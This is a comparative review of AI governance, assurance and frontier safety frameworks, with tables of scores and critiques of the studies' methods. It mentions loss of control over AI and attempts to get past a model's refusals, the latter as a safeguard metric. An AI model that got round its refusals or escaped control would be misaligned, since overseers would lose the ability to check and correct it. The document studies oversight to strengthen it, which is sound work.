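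The grid has the fewest tools for end users and affected communities in the early stages. No validated tool helps end users judge whether a system is worth building, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, does this for affected communities. Most tools for these two groups concern monitoring. One collects users' reports of failures, and another, a browser extension, helps people see who may be targeting them with political advertising. These tools can be useful, but Kuehnert and colleagues point out that people can use them only after a system is running, when the harm may already have happened.

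Only three validated tools address both the decision to use AI and later monitoring. Two of them, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework for auditors and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, address all nine stages of the lifecycle.

Some features of the grid limit what it can show about large-scale systems. Kuehnert and colleagues classified tools by the stage they address, not the stage at which people use them. A model card, a short document describing a model's purpose and limits, counts under model building even if a customer reads it a year after release. They also grouped auditors with the staff who test and install a system, so the grid cannot show whether auditors in particular lack tools. They have no separate stage for incidents. Their definition of monitoring includes responding to a model's behaviour, which could mean anything from adjusting a threshold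 to shutting down a service.

Two of the reviewers labelled a small sample independently and agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for groups of people. The two reviewers then labelled the rest individually.

### How much space monitoring, audits and incidents receive

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* gives the most direct count of late-stage measures. From its 13 documents, the researchers extracted 831 separate measures for reducing AI risk and sorted them into 23 categories. Six of these bear on what happens after release:

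| Category | Measures | Share of 831 | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 6% | 9 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 4% | 9 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 4% | 11 |
| Access for outside examiners | 19 | 2% | 7 |
| Users' rights and ways to seek redress | 19 | 2% | 5 |

Testing and auditing is the largest of the 23 categories, with more measures than monitoring and both incident categories combined, partly because it includes both tests before release and audits of running systems. Outside auditors need access to the model, but only seven of the documents contain a measure that would provide it. More documents cover reporting an incident than cover containing one and restoring the service, although a company has to do both.

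These numbers show how many different measures the documents contain, not how demanding those measures are. A document that lists ten ways to monitor a model adds ten to the count, while one that requires a company to check its model every week adds one. Two long documents, NIST's companion on generative AI and a UK government paper on frontier AI safety, supply 45% of the measures. The boundaries between categories are also uncertain. Another 125 measures fall under "risk management", which some documents define broadly enough to include monitoring, so the 6% figure may be too low. Most of the documents address developers of the most capable models, and the researchers note that the documents pay less attention to organisations that buy AI.

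Government documents show a different pattern. Researchers at MIT and CSET used a language model to classify the archive where Hung and colleagues got their US federal documents. In April 2026, they expanded the project to more than 1,000 documents and added lifecycle stages to the classification, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* reports that these documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment, operation and monitoring. It treats this as a weakness and recommends more attention to data collection and processing.

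That looks like the opposite of what Kuehnert and colleagues found, but both results can be true, because governments write about the harm systems do in use, while the people who make tools are often researchers who build models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that most of the documents are American and that the language model tends to overstate a document's coverage when it uses governance vocabulary.

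### Whether the wording is precise enough to follow

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a line-by-line review of three documents: NIST's framework, ALTAI, and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The five researchers recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken an organisation's security or expose sensitive data, and they found 136. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection that favoured the most serious concerns, and the researchers dropped twelve on their advice.

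Several of the concerns involve monitoring and incidents. NIST's text calls for "regular tracking" without specifying a frequency or a method, so a bank could comply by checking its chatbot once a year. The text also refers to systems that exceed risk tolerances without defining what that means. The researchers also found weak guidance on logging and no clear channel for third parties to report problems.

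The researchers rated each concern from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for severity, and multiplied the two to get a risk score of up to 20. From these scores they built four measures:

- **Risk Severity Index (RSI):** the average risk score of a document's concerns.
- **Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS):** the share of a document's total risk that comes from one type of flaw, such as ambiguous wording or an under-defined process.
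- **Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI):** a combination of each flaw's share of the concerns with its share of the risk, which the researchers use as a sign of exposure to attack.
- **Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP):** the share of concerns with a high or extremely high risk rating, which the researchers treat as risk that compliance leaves unaddressed.

| | NIST | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
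|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| RSI | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| RCVS (average) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| AVPI | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| CSGP as published ("unaddressed") | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |
| CSGP recalculated from the published counts | 63% | 61% | 63% |

The main result is the published CSGP figures, which are shares of the concerns the researchers found in each text, not of all the risks an AI system faces. The 80% for the ICO toolkit therefore does not mean that it misses four out of five security risks.

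The figures also don't match the study's own data. The researchers rated 49 of NIST's 78 concerns as high or extremely high, along with 17 of ALTAI's 28 and 19 of the ICO toolkit's 30. By their stated definition the three documents come out almost level, and the ranking disappears. (One table in the study swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI, and a later passage gives NIST 56.41%.)

The RCVS and AVPI values have less to do with security than their names suggest. The RCVS values for any one document add up to 1, so their average depends only on how many types of flaw the researchers found. The average must be 0.25 with four types, as for NIST and the ICO toolkit, and 0.33 with three, as for ALTAI. The AVPI is high when most concerns are of the same type. ALTAI's is 0.51 because 19 of its 28 concerns were under-defined processes, which doesn't show that an attacker has more ways in.

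ALTAI is meant to help teams build trustworthy AI, and the ICO toolkit is meant to protect people's rights over their data. The researchers concede that neither was written as a security standard, and they do not claim that either fails at its original purpose. Their claim is that many organisations use the documents as security guides anyway, but they cite other work for this and did not measure it themselves.

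The reply is a good defence of the two documents, but it does not help a company that has completed ALTAI and believes its model is now safe from attack. It is a weaker defence of NIST's framework, because that framework lists security among the features of a trustworthy system. The line-by-line findings are useful whatever the faults of the metrics, because a reader can look up "regular tracking" and see that the text gives no frequency. The study's examples of real harm are less convincing, because they include a 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at Cloudflare, both from before any of the three documents existed.

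*A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between two health care documents written for the same purpose. One is the voluntary guide from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American consortium that includes academic medical centres, technology companies and federal agencies. The other is South Korea's government-issued Trustworthy AI guideline. Seven raters, four in the United States and three in South Korea, independently scored both documents from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), then discussed their differences until they agreed.

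| Dimension | CHAI | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Lifecycle coverage | 4 | 5 |
| Design and tools | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 3 | 5 |
| Range of stakeholders | 4 | 4 |
| Operational maturity | 2 | 4 |
| Public accessibility | 5 | 3 |

CHAI lost its point on lifecycle coverage because its guide focuses on development and evaluation and has less detail on monitoring after deployment. Two of the seven raters had initially given it a 3, the score for a document that covers several stages but omits validation or monitoring. The Korean guideline got full marks for step-by-step oversight that continues once the system is in use.

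One-point differences like this deserve little weight. Before discussion, agreement between the raters (Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters) was 0.64 for CHAI and 0.47 for the Korean guideline. Two raters gave the guideline's core principles a 3 and five gave them a 5, a split that the final score of 5 doesn't show. The gap in operational maturity is more reliable, because all seven raters gave the Korean guideline a 4 and none gave CHAI more than a 3.

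A hospital that has completed CHAI's model card has already written a monitoring plan, which Vigeant and colleagues suggest it could reuse in the Korean impact assessment. They also conclude that both voluntary and governmental routes can lead to robust assurance. Their evidence cannot support that conclusion, because they examined documents rather than hospitals and say they did not evaluate effectiveness or patient safety.

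### Where the reviews agree, and the limits of reading texts

Most of the reviews find that frameworks mention monitoring more often than they explain it. This finding is fairly reliable because the researchers used different methods, from counting stages, tools and measures to reading individual sentences. But the reviews are not fully independent because several of them cover NIST's framework and ALTAI, so a weakness in either can be counted repeatedly and mistaken for a weakness of the whole field.

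Auditing looks better covered, but the totals are less specific to auditing than they seem, because the reviews tend to group audits with testing, or auditors with other staff. None of the reviews establishes how many frameworks specify what an auditor should examine in a system that has been running for a year.

Evidence of agreement is weakest for incident handling, because only *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* gives it its own categories. The other reviews include it under "monitoring" or "operation". Part of the difficulty is that people who write about incidents use different terms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between how people define, monitor and report incidents, and offers monitoring guidelines and a reporting template as starting points for aligning frameworks.

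None of these reviews shows whether anyone follows the frameworks. Xia and colleagues chose frameworks they believed organisations were using, but did not check how many used them or how thoroughly. The Korean guideline scored 4 for operational maturity because it is implemented nationally through legislation, but no rater visited a hospital to see whether staff carried out the monitoring steps.

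Whether following a framework helps is a separate question, which Kuehnert and colleagues come closest to addressing when they ask whether the makers of each tool had tested it. Such a test can prove little, as model cards show. Their creators validated them with two hypothetical case studies and intended them to serve affected communities, among others. Later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms that may matter more to those communities.

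A gap in a framework is more informative to a buyer than a tick. If a framework has no incident procedure, the buyer knows it will have to find one elsewhere, but the presence of a procedure doesn't show whether staff can carry it out, for example when a chatbot is giving wrong answers at night and the supplier's office is closed.

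## A benchmark of thirteen audit and assurance frameworks

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) is concerned with organisations whose AI agents run around the clock and change faster than anyone can review them. Procedures that rely on staff being available to respond are better suited to systems that change slowly and fail during office hours. The three researchers, from Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, scored thirteen audit and assurance frameworks on whether they could support assurance that runs continuously and mostly without people. By their scoring, none of the thirteen can, and the only framework that passed is TAIP, which they propose in the same paper.

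The benchmark uses "large-scale" mainly to mean many fast-changing agents spread across many tools, which it calls horizontal scale. It pairs this with vertical scale, the growing number of rules, risks and controls an organisation has to track. It gives much less attention to the bank's problem of a model that arrives through a chain of suppliers.

### Why assurance might have to be continuous

In a traditional audit, auditors collect documents, interview staff and write a report on the system as they found it. Lupo and colleagues argue that this cannot work for agents, because an agent may call several tools and disappear within seconds, and a second copy given the same task may behave differently. If every agent needs its own review, an organisation will run out of auditors, time and usable records.

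Lupo and colleagues want trustworthiness to be a signal that someone can read at any time, instead of a dated certificate. Their model is computer security. Companies used to show that their networks were secure by passing periodic checks against a list. As attacks became faster, companies moved to posture management, in which software constantly collects data on whether each safeguard is working and compares the results with a threshold.

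For the bank, this would mean using software to check the chatbot's answers about fees against the bank's terms every day. Someone would first have to turn those terms into rules that the software can apply.

*The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem*, an undated article from the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, makes the same case, arguing that when agents make thousands of decisions a day, documents go out of date quickly and interviews lose much of their value as evidence. Deloitte has an interest in this conclusion because it sells assurance services, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Poole (2026), in a speech for Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, likewise said that assurance has to test what is really happening beneath a sensible-sounding committee paper. Poole's point supports examining a system's actual behaviour, but a person who reads 200 conversations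 a month also does that.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SMACTR, also makes a serious case for slow audits. It calls auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and considers it critical to slow down when the stakes are high. One of its two invented examples is a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Weighing these errors against each other requires a value judgment, and the audit may lead the company to cancel the project. The paper tells auditors to interview the people who built the system and to look for what the metrics leave out.

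Daily measurements can't settle whether such a tool should exist, but they become useful once someone has decided that it should and has defined acceptable performance. A SMACTR audit takes place before launch, while Lupo and colleagues worry mostly about what happens afterwards, so a company could reasonably use both approaches. But a slow audit, however well done, will score low on a benchmark that treats continuous, automated assurance as the goal.

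### How 20,973 records became thirteen frameworks

Lupo and colleagues searched four academic sources (ACM, IEEE, Springer and Scopus) and found 20,973 records, not counting those they found by following references. They removed 1,904 duplicates, screened the remaining 19,069 records and selected 124 papers to read in full. They kept thirteen frameworks and rejected the other 111 papers, mostly because those papers were about using AI to help auditors rather than methods for auditing AI.

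The large starting number makes the search look more exhaustive than it was. *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, by Ward, Stanley and colleagues from the US research organisation MITRE, counts more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance. Academic databases are also a poor place to look for company policies and commercial standards. The benchmark leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 and all frontier safety frameworks, but it includes the professional association ISACA's *IT Audit Framework*, a guide to auditing information technology in general.

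All thirteen frameworks date from 2024 or earlier, so most were written before companies used AI agents widely. The benchmark omits newer work such as *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). That paper describes assurance as constructive and potentially voluntary, and auditing as more retrospective and punitive. Lupo and colleagues score audit and assurance frameworks on the same scale.

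### The chain from a regulation to a piece of evidence

Before scoring anything, Lupo and colleagues worked out what a complete assurance process would contain. They studied guidance from regulators, managers, engineers and auditors, along with earlier formal models that each covered one stretch of the process, such as recording risks or organising tests. They joined these into a single chain, which would look like this for the bank:

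| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Regulation | A rule against misleading customers about charges |
| Claim | Management states that the chatbot describes fees correctly |
| Risk or policy | The chatbot may promise a refund that the terms rule out |
| Control | A daily check of answers about fees |
| Evidence | A dated pass or fail for each answer checked |
| Audit | A comparison of the pass rate with an agreed minimum |
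| Feedback | Management corrects the chatbot or withdraws the claim |

The chain lets someone trace a failed check back to the promise it undermines. Without the middle links, the bank could have thousands of conversation logs and a policy on honest dealing, but nobody would know which logs were relevant to the policy.

Lupo and colleagues group the links into three pillars for scoring. Governance covers the claims, the risks and the acceptable level of performance. Operations covers the evidence a running system produces, and audit covers the method for judging that evidence. No pillar is dedicated to incident handling. The chain ends with feedback to management, but the published criteria don't cover whether a framework explains how to contain a fault or whom to warn.

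### The capability ladder

Each framework gets a level from 0 to 5 in each pillar. Lupo and colleagues call this scale a capability ladder.

| Level | Name | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ad hoc | No defined process |
| 1 | Document-centric | Principles or checklists, with static documents as evidence |
| 2 | Structured | Defined risks, controls, roles or stages, but people still gather and check the evidence |
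| 3 | Machine-ingestible | A data format or interface that lets software do part of the work |
| 4 | Posture-ready | Reusable profiles, continuous evidence and automated checks |
| 5 | Ecosystem | Results that organisations can share, and audits that AI agents carry out |

The target is Level 4, which requires a reusable, versioned governance profile that sets out claims, controls and thresholds. It also requires a continuous feed of machine-readable evidence from operations, and an audit rule for calculating an overall result from the individual checks and keeping it up to date.

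Scorers determine a framework's level by answering 22 yes-or-no questions, seven each for governance and operations and eight for audit. Six rules govern what counts as evidence for a "yes". The most important is that an instruction to do something earns no credit unless the framework also supplies the template, data format or other artefact for doing it. For example, an instruction to keep a risk register doesn't count unless the framework specifies the register's fields. Similarly, a reference to automation counts only if the framework specifies the interface or the logic.

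This is a good rule for a buyer because it separates frameworks that a team could start using right away from those that would first need months of interpretation. It also deals with the most common fault in coverage tables, which is crediting a framework for covering a topic it only mentions.

Further constraints stop a framework from scoring well on audit alone. Its audit score cannot exceed 2 if governance or operations is low, and can reach 4 only if both of those pillars also score 4. The reasoning is that nobody can automatically verify a policy that doesn't exist or check evidence that no one collects.

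The caps apply in only one direction, so a framework can score 4 in operations with nothing in governance, and one of the thirteen does. Five others score 2 in audit, the level of the cap. The paper doesn't give their uncapped scores, so it is unclear whether the caps lowered any of them.

#### Why NIST's framework scores 2, 1 and 0

NIST's risk management framework shows how the rules work, because it covers monitoring and incidents quite fully and gets almost no credit for it.

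In governance, the NIST framework fits level 2 because it sorts the work into functions, categories and subcategories, and calls for clear roles and responsibilities. It does not reach a higher level because NIST deliberately prescribes neither a template for profiles nor a level of acceptable risk. Each organisation sets its own, so the framework contains no threshold that software could apply.

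For operations, NIST lists several outcomes that bear directly on the bank's problem. Organisations should monitor how a system behaves in production, carry out monitoring plans that include incident response and recovery, and tell affected communities about incidents and errors. These provisions receive no credit under the artefact rule because the framework supplies no log format, sampling plan or incident form, though they would all count in a comparison based on mentions. NIST still reaches level 1 because it repeatedly calls for documentation.

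NIST recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, but it sets out no steps for them to follow. Lupo and colleagues give it 0 for audit because it has no method for turning measurements into a formal audit verdict. The caps do not affect this score.

The rules don't determine every score. A strict scorer could apply the artefact rule to governance as well and give NIST a 1, since NIST doesn't supply a risk register either. Lupo and colleagues explain the 0 for audit in some detail but not the 1 for operations, and they publish only a summary of the 22 questions, so an outsider can reconstruct the scores but not check them.

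In SMACTR, by contrast, Raji and colleagues name the documents that auditors and engineers should produce at each stage, and supply templates and a worked example about a photo booth that detects smiles. SMACTR therefore scores 2 for both operations and audit. Its governance score is lower than NIST's because it relies largely on whatever principles the company has already adopted.

### The results

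The groups below are those in the paper's results table.

| Framework | Type | Group | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capAI | Conformity assessment for the EU AI Act | A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GAFAI | General audit framework for AI | A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Assurance Audits | Outside audit against published criteria | A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Z-Inspection | Process for assessing trustworthy AI | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
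| Algorithm Assurance | Guide to auditing AI applications | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ITAF | Framework for IT auditors | A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary risk management | B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SMACTR | Internal audit before launch | B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ALTAI | Self-assessment questions | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethics-Based Auditing | Audit against ethical principles | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TAII | Method for implementing trustworthy AI | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
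| Hybrid-DLT | Evidence records on a blockchain | C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SAO | Linked data for accountability records | C | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| TAIP (the authors' own) | Continuous assurance | C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 39 scores given to the thirteen existing frameworks, only four are above 2, and the highest, a 4, belongs to Hybrid-DLT. Even an organisation that combined the best framework for each pillar would score only 3, 4 and 2, leaving it with plenty of data but no automated way to judge it. capAI and GAFAI are the most balanced, as the only two that score at least 2 in every pillar.

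Lupo and colleagues sort the frameworks into three groups by what they lack. Those in Group A have an audit procedure but rely on documents. A good example is *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), which provides an internal review protocol, a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems and an optional scorecard for customers. The scorecard might well have helped the bank choose a supplier, but someone would have had to fill it in again after the model changed in May.

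*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), also in Group A, has qualified outsiders check a system against transparent criteria and publish part of the result. Its creators adapted it to New York City's law on bias audits, and some of them had carried out such audits. This kind of procedure suits a law that requires a formal verdict, but not a company that wants to know whether its agents misbehaved overnight.

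Group B consists of frameworks that have principles or risk categories but little guidance on how to carry out an audit. ALTAI contains useful questions, but the team decides for itself whether the answers are good enough.

Group C has the reverse problem. Hybrid-DLT continuously records evidence on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, and SAO uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts and the links between them. Neither defines acceptable performance. With such a framework, the bank would have a record of every refund its chatbot wrongly promised but no rule for when to step in.

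The distinction between documents and machine-readable evidence matters less than it did when researchers wrote most of these frameworks, because language models can now read long documents and extract the relevant passages, as they did in several of the reviews of framework texts. But a document still describes the system only as it was at the time of writing, so it doesn't cover later updates.

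### A ladder designed by the winner

TAIP is the only framework that scores 4 in every pillar. Lupo and colleagues created both TAIP and the ladder, and they acknowledge that the ladder's design could unintentionally favour their framework. In response, they say they applied strict evidence rules, required tangible artefacts, and did not let strength in one pillar hide weakness in another.

These precautions guard against generous marking but don't address the more important choice of what the ladder's top level should require. Level 4 in governance requires a "posture profile", TAIP's own name for its main input. If the top level had instead required interviews with affected people or the power to stop a launch, SMACTR would probably have scored near the top and TAIP well below it.

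TAIP's creators probably also scored it less strictly than the other frameworks. They describe it as a conceptual architecture and list reference implementations and code samples as future work. They concede that it has no ready-made library of connectors to testing tools and no standard machine-readable format for sharing profiles between organisations, but they count these gaps only against level 5. A 4 here means that the paper specifies how continuous assurance would work and gives a worked example with Microsoft 365 Copilot at an invented firm, not that anyone has run it on a real company's agents.

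The way TAIP calculates its results raises another question. Each test produces a series of passes and fails, and its success rate is the share of passes. The rate for a broader objective is a weighted sum of the rates beneath it:

s(objective) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

TAIP compares each rate with a minimum the organisation has chosen. In the paper's example, a daily test for drift in a model's performance succeeds on 18 of 20 days, a rate of 0.90. The organisation set a minimum of 0.95 for this risk, so the risk fails. The overall claim needs only 0.90, so it gets a green light.

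Lupo and colleagues recognise that adding scores together can dilute a local failure. They respond that TAIP checks every level separately and records the failed risk as an exception, which should prompt someone to fix it. That works if managers read the exceptions, but a board that looks only at the colours would see nothing wrong. The weighted sum also lets a strong test make up for a weak one, although the ladder doesn't let strong governance make up for a weak audit.

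TAIP also doesn't assess the quality of the tests that supply its evidence, and relies on someone else to govern and validate them. If the bank's daily check couldn't recognise a wrongly promised refund, TAIP would report the chatbot as healthy even when it made that mistake.

#### Mistakes in the tables

The paper contains several inconsistencies, and one makes it unclear which of two frameworks received the scores of 1, 1 and 1. The list of selected frameworks includes *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, which Akula and Garibay wrote in 2021, but the results table instead lists *Algorithm Assurance*, a 2023 book chapter by Boer, Beer and Praat.

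The results table also contradicts the text on SMACTR, placing it in Group B with the lists of principles rather than in Group A with the procedures that rely on documents. Its audit score of 2 fits Group A better. According to the text, Group B frameworks often reach level 2 in governance and sometimes level 3, but in the table only NIST's reaches 2 and none reaches 3. The table also puts TAIP in Group C, whose defining weakness is a lack of governance, despite giving it a governance score of 4.

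Lupo and colleagues also make smaller errors. They date NIST's framework to 2021, though it came out in 2023, and they credit capAI to two authors, one of whom is not among the six people who wrote it. The errors suggest that nobody checked the tables against the text, but they don't suggest bad faith. Lupo and colleagues don't report having a second person score the frameworks independently, and they don't publish the evidence behind each score.

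The main finding holds despite most of these problems. If all 39 scores were one level too low, capAI and GAFAI would rise to 4, 3 and 3, and still no existing framework would reach level 4 in all three pillars. Only errors of two levels would change that. The sorting into groups is much less reliable, as SMACTR shows, and a one-point difference is not a good reason to choose one framework over another.

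The choice of frameworks is a bigger weakness than the scoring. The benchmark left out dozens of frameworks, and a single suitable one among them would disprove the claim that the field has nothing ready for continuous assurance. The results support only the narrower conclusion that none of these thirteen frameworks, all from 2024 or earlier and most from academic or public bodies, specifies continuous assurance from end to end.

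### Should NIST's framework score zero for audit?

NIST's score of 0 is the result most likely to mislead, because the artefact rule counts the framework's flexibility as a lack of content. NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size, in any sector and under any legal system, and describes it as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". A fixed incident form or error threshold that suited a hospital would be useless to a games company, so NIST left such details out on purpose and put suggested actions in a separate online playbook.

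NIST's framework also fits awkwardly with the benchmark's entry condition, that a framework should claim to support the audit and assurance of AI. It covers testing and independent review at length but is not presented as an audit method. Lupo and colleagues partly accept this when they call it a governance reference. They also built TAIP around NIST's cycle of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which they say provided the vocabulary for assurance but no mechanism for carrying it out.

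The score fairly describes what the document contains, and a buyer can use it that way. If the bank's supplier says it follows NIST's framework, the bank learns something about how the supplier organises its work. The bank should then ask which audit procedure the supplier uses, who carries it out and what records they examine, because the framework leaves all three to the supplier.

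## Ratings of AI companies' frontier safety frameworks

The benchmark of thirteen frameworks left out the policies that AI companies write for their own most capable models. These frontier safety frameworks need a separate comparison, partly because they deal directly with the largest general-purpose models, whereas a team could also apply ALTAI to a small credit-scoring tool. Lawmakers have also begun to rely on them. California requires large developers to publish one, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply one. As a result, a regulator may have to decide whether a company kept a vague promise that previously mattered mainly to its reputation.

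Most companies track two to four dangers in these frameworks, sometimes including loss of control over the AI itself. The bank whose chatbot promised refunds would find nothing about refunds in them, but it could learn whether the developer of the underlying model re-tests it after release, allows outside audits and has a plan for incidents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists evaluation after deployment and internal and external oversight among the features these policies share. Ratings try to measure how firmly each company commits to these features.

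### The 2024 grading rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for grading the frameworks and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. Only four companies had published a framework at the time.

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
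| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
| Can outsiders check either of these? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders give each criterion one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). A grade of C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement. Graders judge credibility partly by whether they can trace a clear causal path from the company's thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk.

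Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade safety frameworks: a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades) or an audit with access to confidential information and key staff. Only an auditor would have much chance of finding out whether a company follows its policy.

The paper does not grade any real company, and its grades are only illustrations. It also acknowledges that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart, that the rubric weights all seven criteria equally although some probably matter more, and that a company might not learn from a poor grade what to change.

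### SaferAI's study of twelve companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the twelve companies that had published frameworks after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They carried out the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores in total. Each score comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can see which sentence lowered its score.

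The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with security, safeguards and monitoring) and governance. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A structured approach with important gaps scores 50%. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

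One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores but did not produce their own, so the study has no measure of agreement between independent scorers.

#### Risk tolerance and the two kinds of indicator

Much of the scoring depends on three terms from risk management. Suppose a company's new model is good at hacking. An ideal framework would contain:

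- **A risk tolerance**, the most risk the company will accept, such as a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.
- **A key risk indicator**, a measurable sign of danger, with a threshold. For instance, the model solves hacking challenges as well as a professional.
- **A key control indicator**, a measurable sign that safeguards work, also with a threshold. For instance, fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the model's refusals succeed.

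Once the model crosses the risk threshold, the company stops developing or deploying it unless the safeguards meet the control threshold. The company should also explain why meeting the control threshold keeps the danger within its tolerance, and this explanation may be the hardest part. For example, if each attempt to get around the model's refusals has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

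None of the twelve frameworks comes close to this ideal. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI sets its limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse and has no equivalent limit for loss of control. No company scores above 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse.

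### The scores

Overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
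| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of every company combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the commitments behind those scores would get 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices such as risk committees and internal audit from banks and airlines but mostly haven't. Analysis has the lowest combined score, possibly because nobody yet knows how to set good numerical thresholds for AI.

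The 54% is probably an optimistic target, because 16 of the 65 best scores come from companies other than the five that led in model capabilities at the time (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to act on them.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. This conflict of interest, which is disclosed in the study, matters for G42's rank but hardly affects the main findings. Without G42, the median stays at 18% and the combined score, calculated with the study's weights, falls by only about one and a half points.

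### Monitoring, audits and incidents

The five scores that bear most directly on what happens after release are these:

| Company | Continuous monitoring | Internal audit | External audit | Incident escalation | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Meta | 24% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
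| Google DeepMind | 24% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 29% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 8% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| xAI | 3% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 9% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Magic | 7% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 12% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

A company's overall rank does not reliably indicate how well it scores on continuous monitoring, audits or incident escalation. Continuous monitoring makes up 12.5% of the total score, the two kinds of audit together make up 5%, and incident escalation makes up about 1.6%. NVIDIA scores highest of the twelve companies on incident escalation, but this adds only about one point to its total.

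**Monitoring** here covers more than measuring a product in use. Two-fifths of the score is for repeated tests of what the model can do, which are largely why Anthropic leads. It is the only company to specify how often it will test in terms of both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Another two-fifths is for checking that safeguards still work. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on this part with 43%, and six companies get 10% or less.

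Spotting new kinds of risk after release counts for only a tenth of the monitoring score, and nine companies get 10% or less on it. Meta does best, with 63%, because it describes periodic workshops on possible threats and says it may add entirely new areas of risk to its framework. However, Meta acts on a new threat only once a model could carry out the whole scenario, which may be too late.

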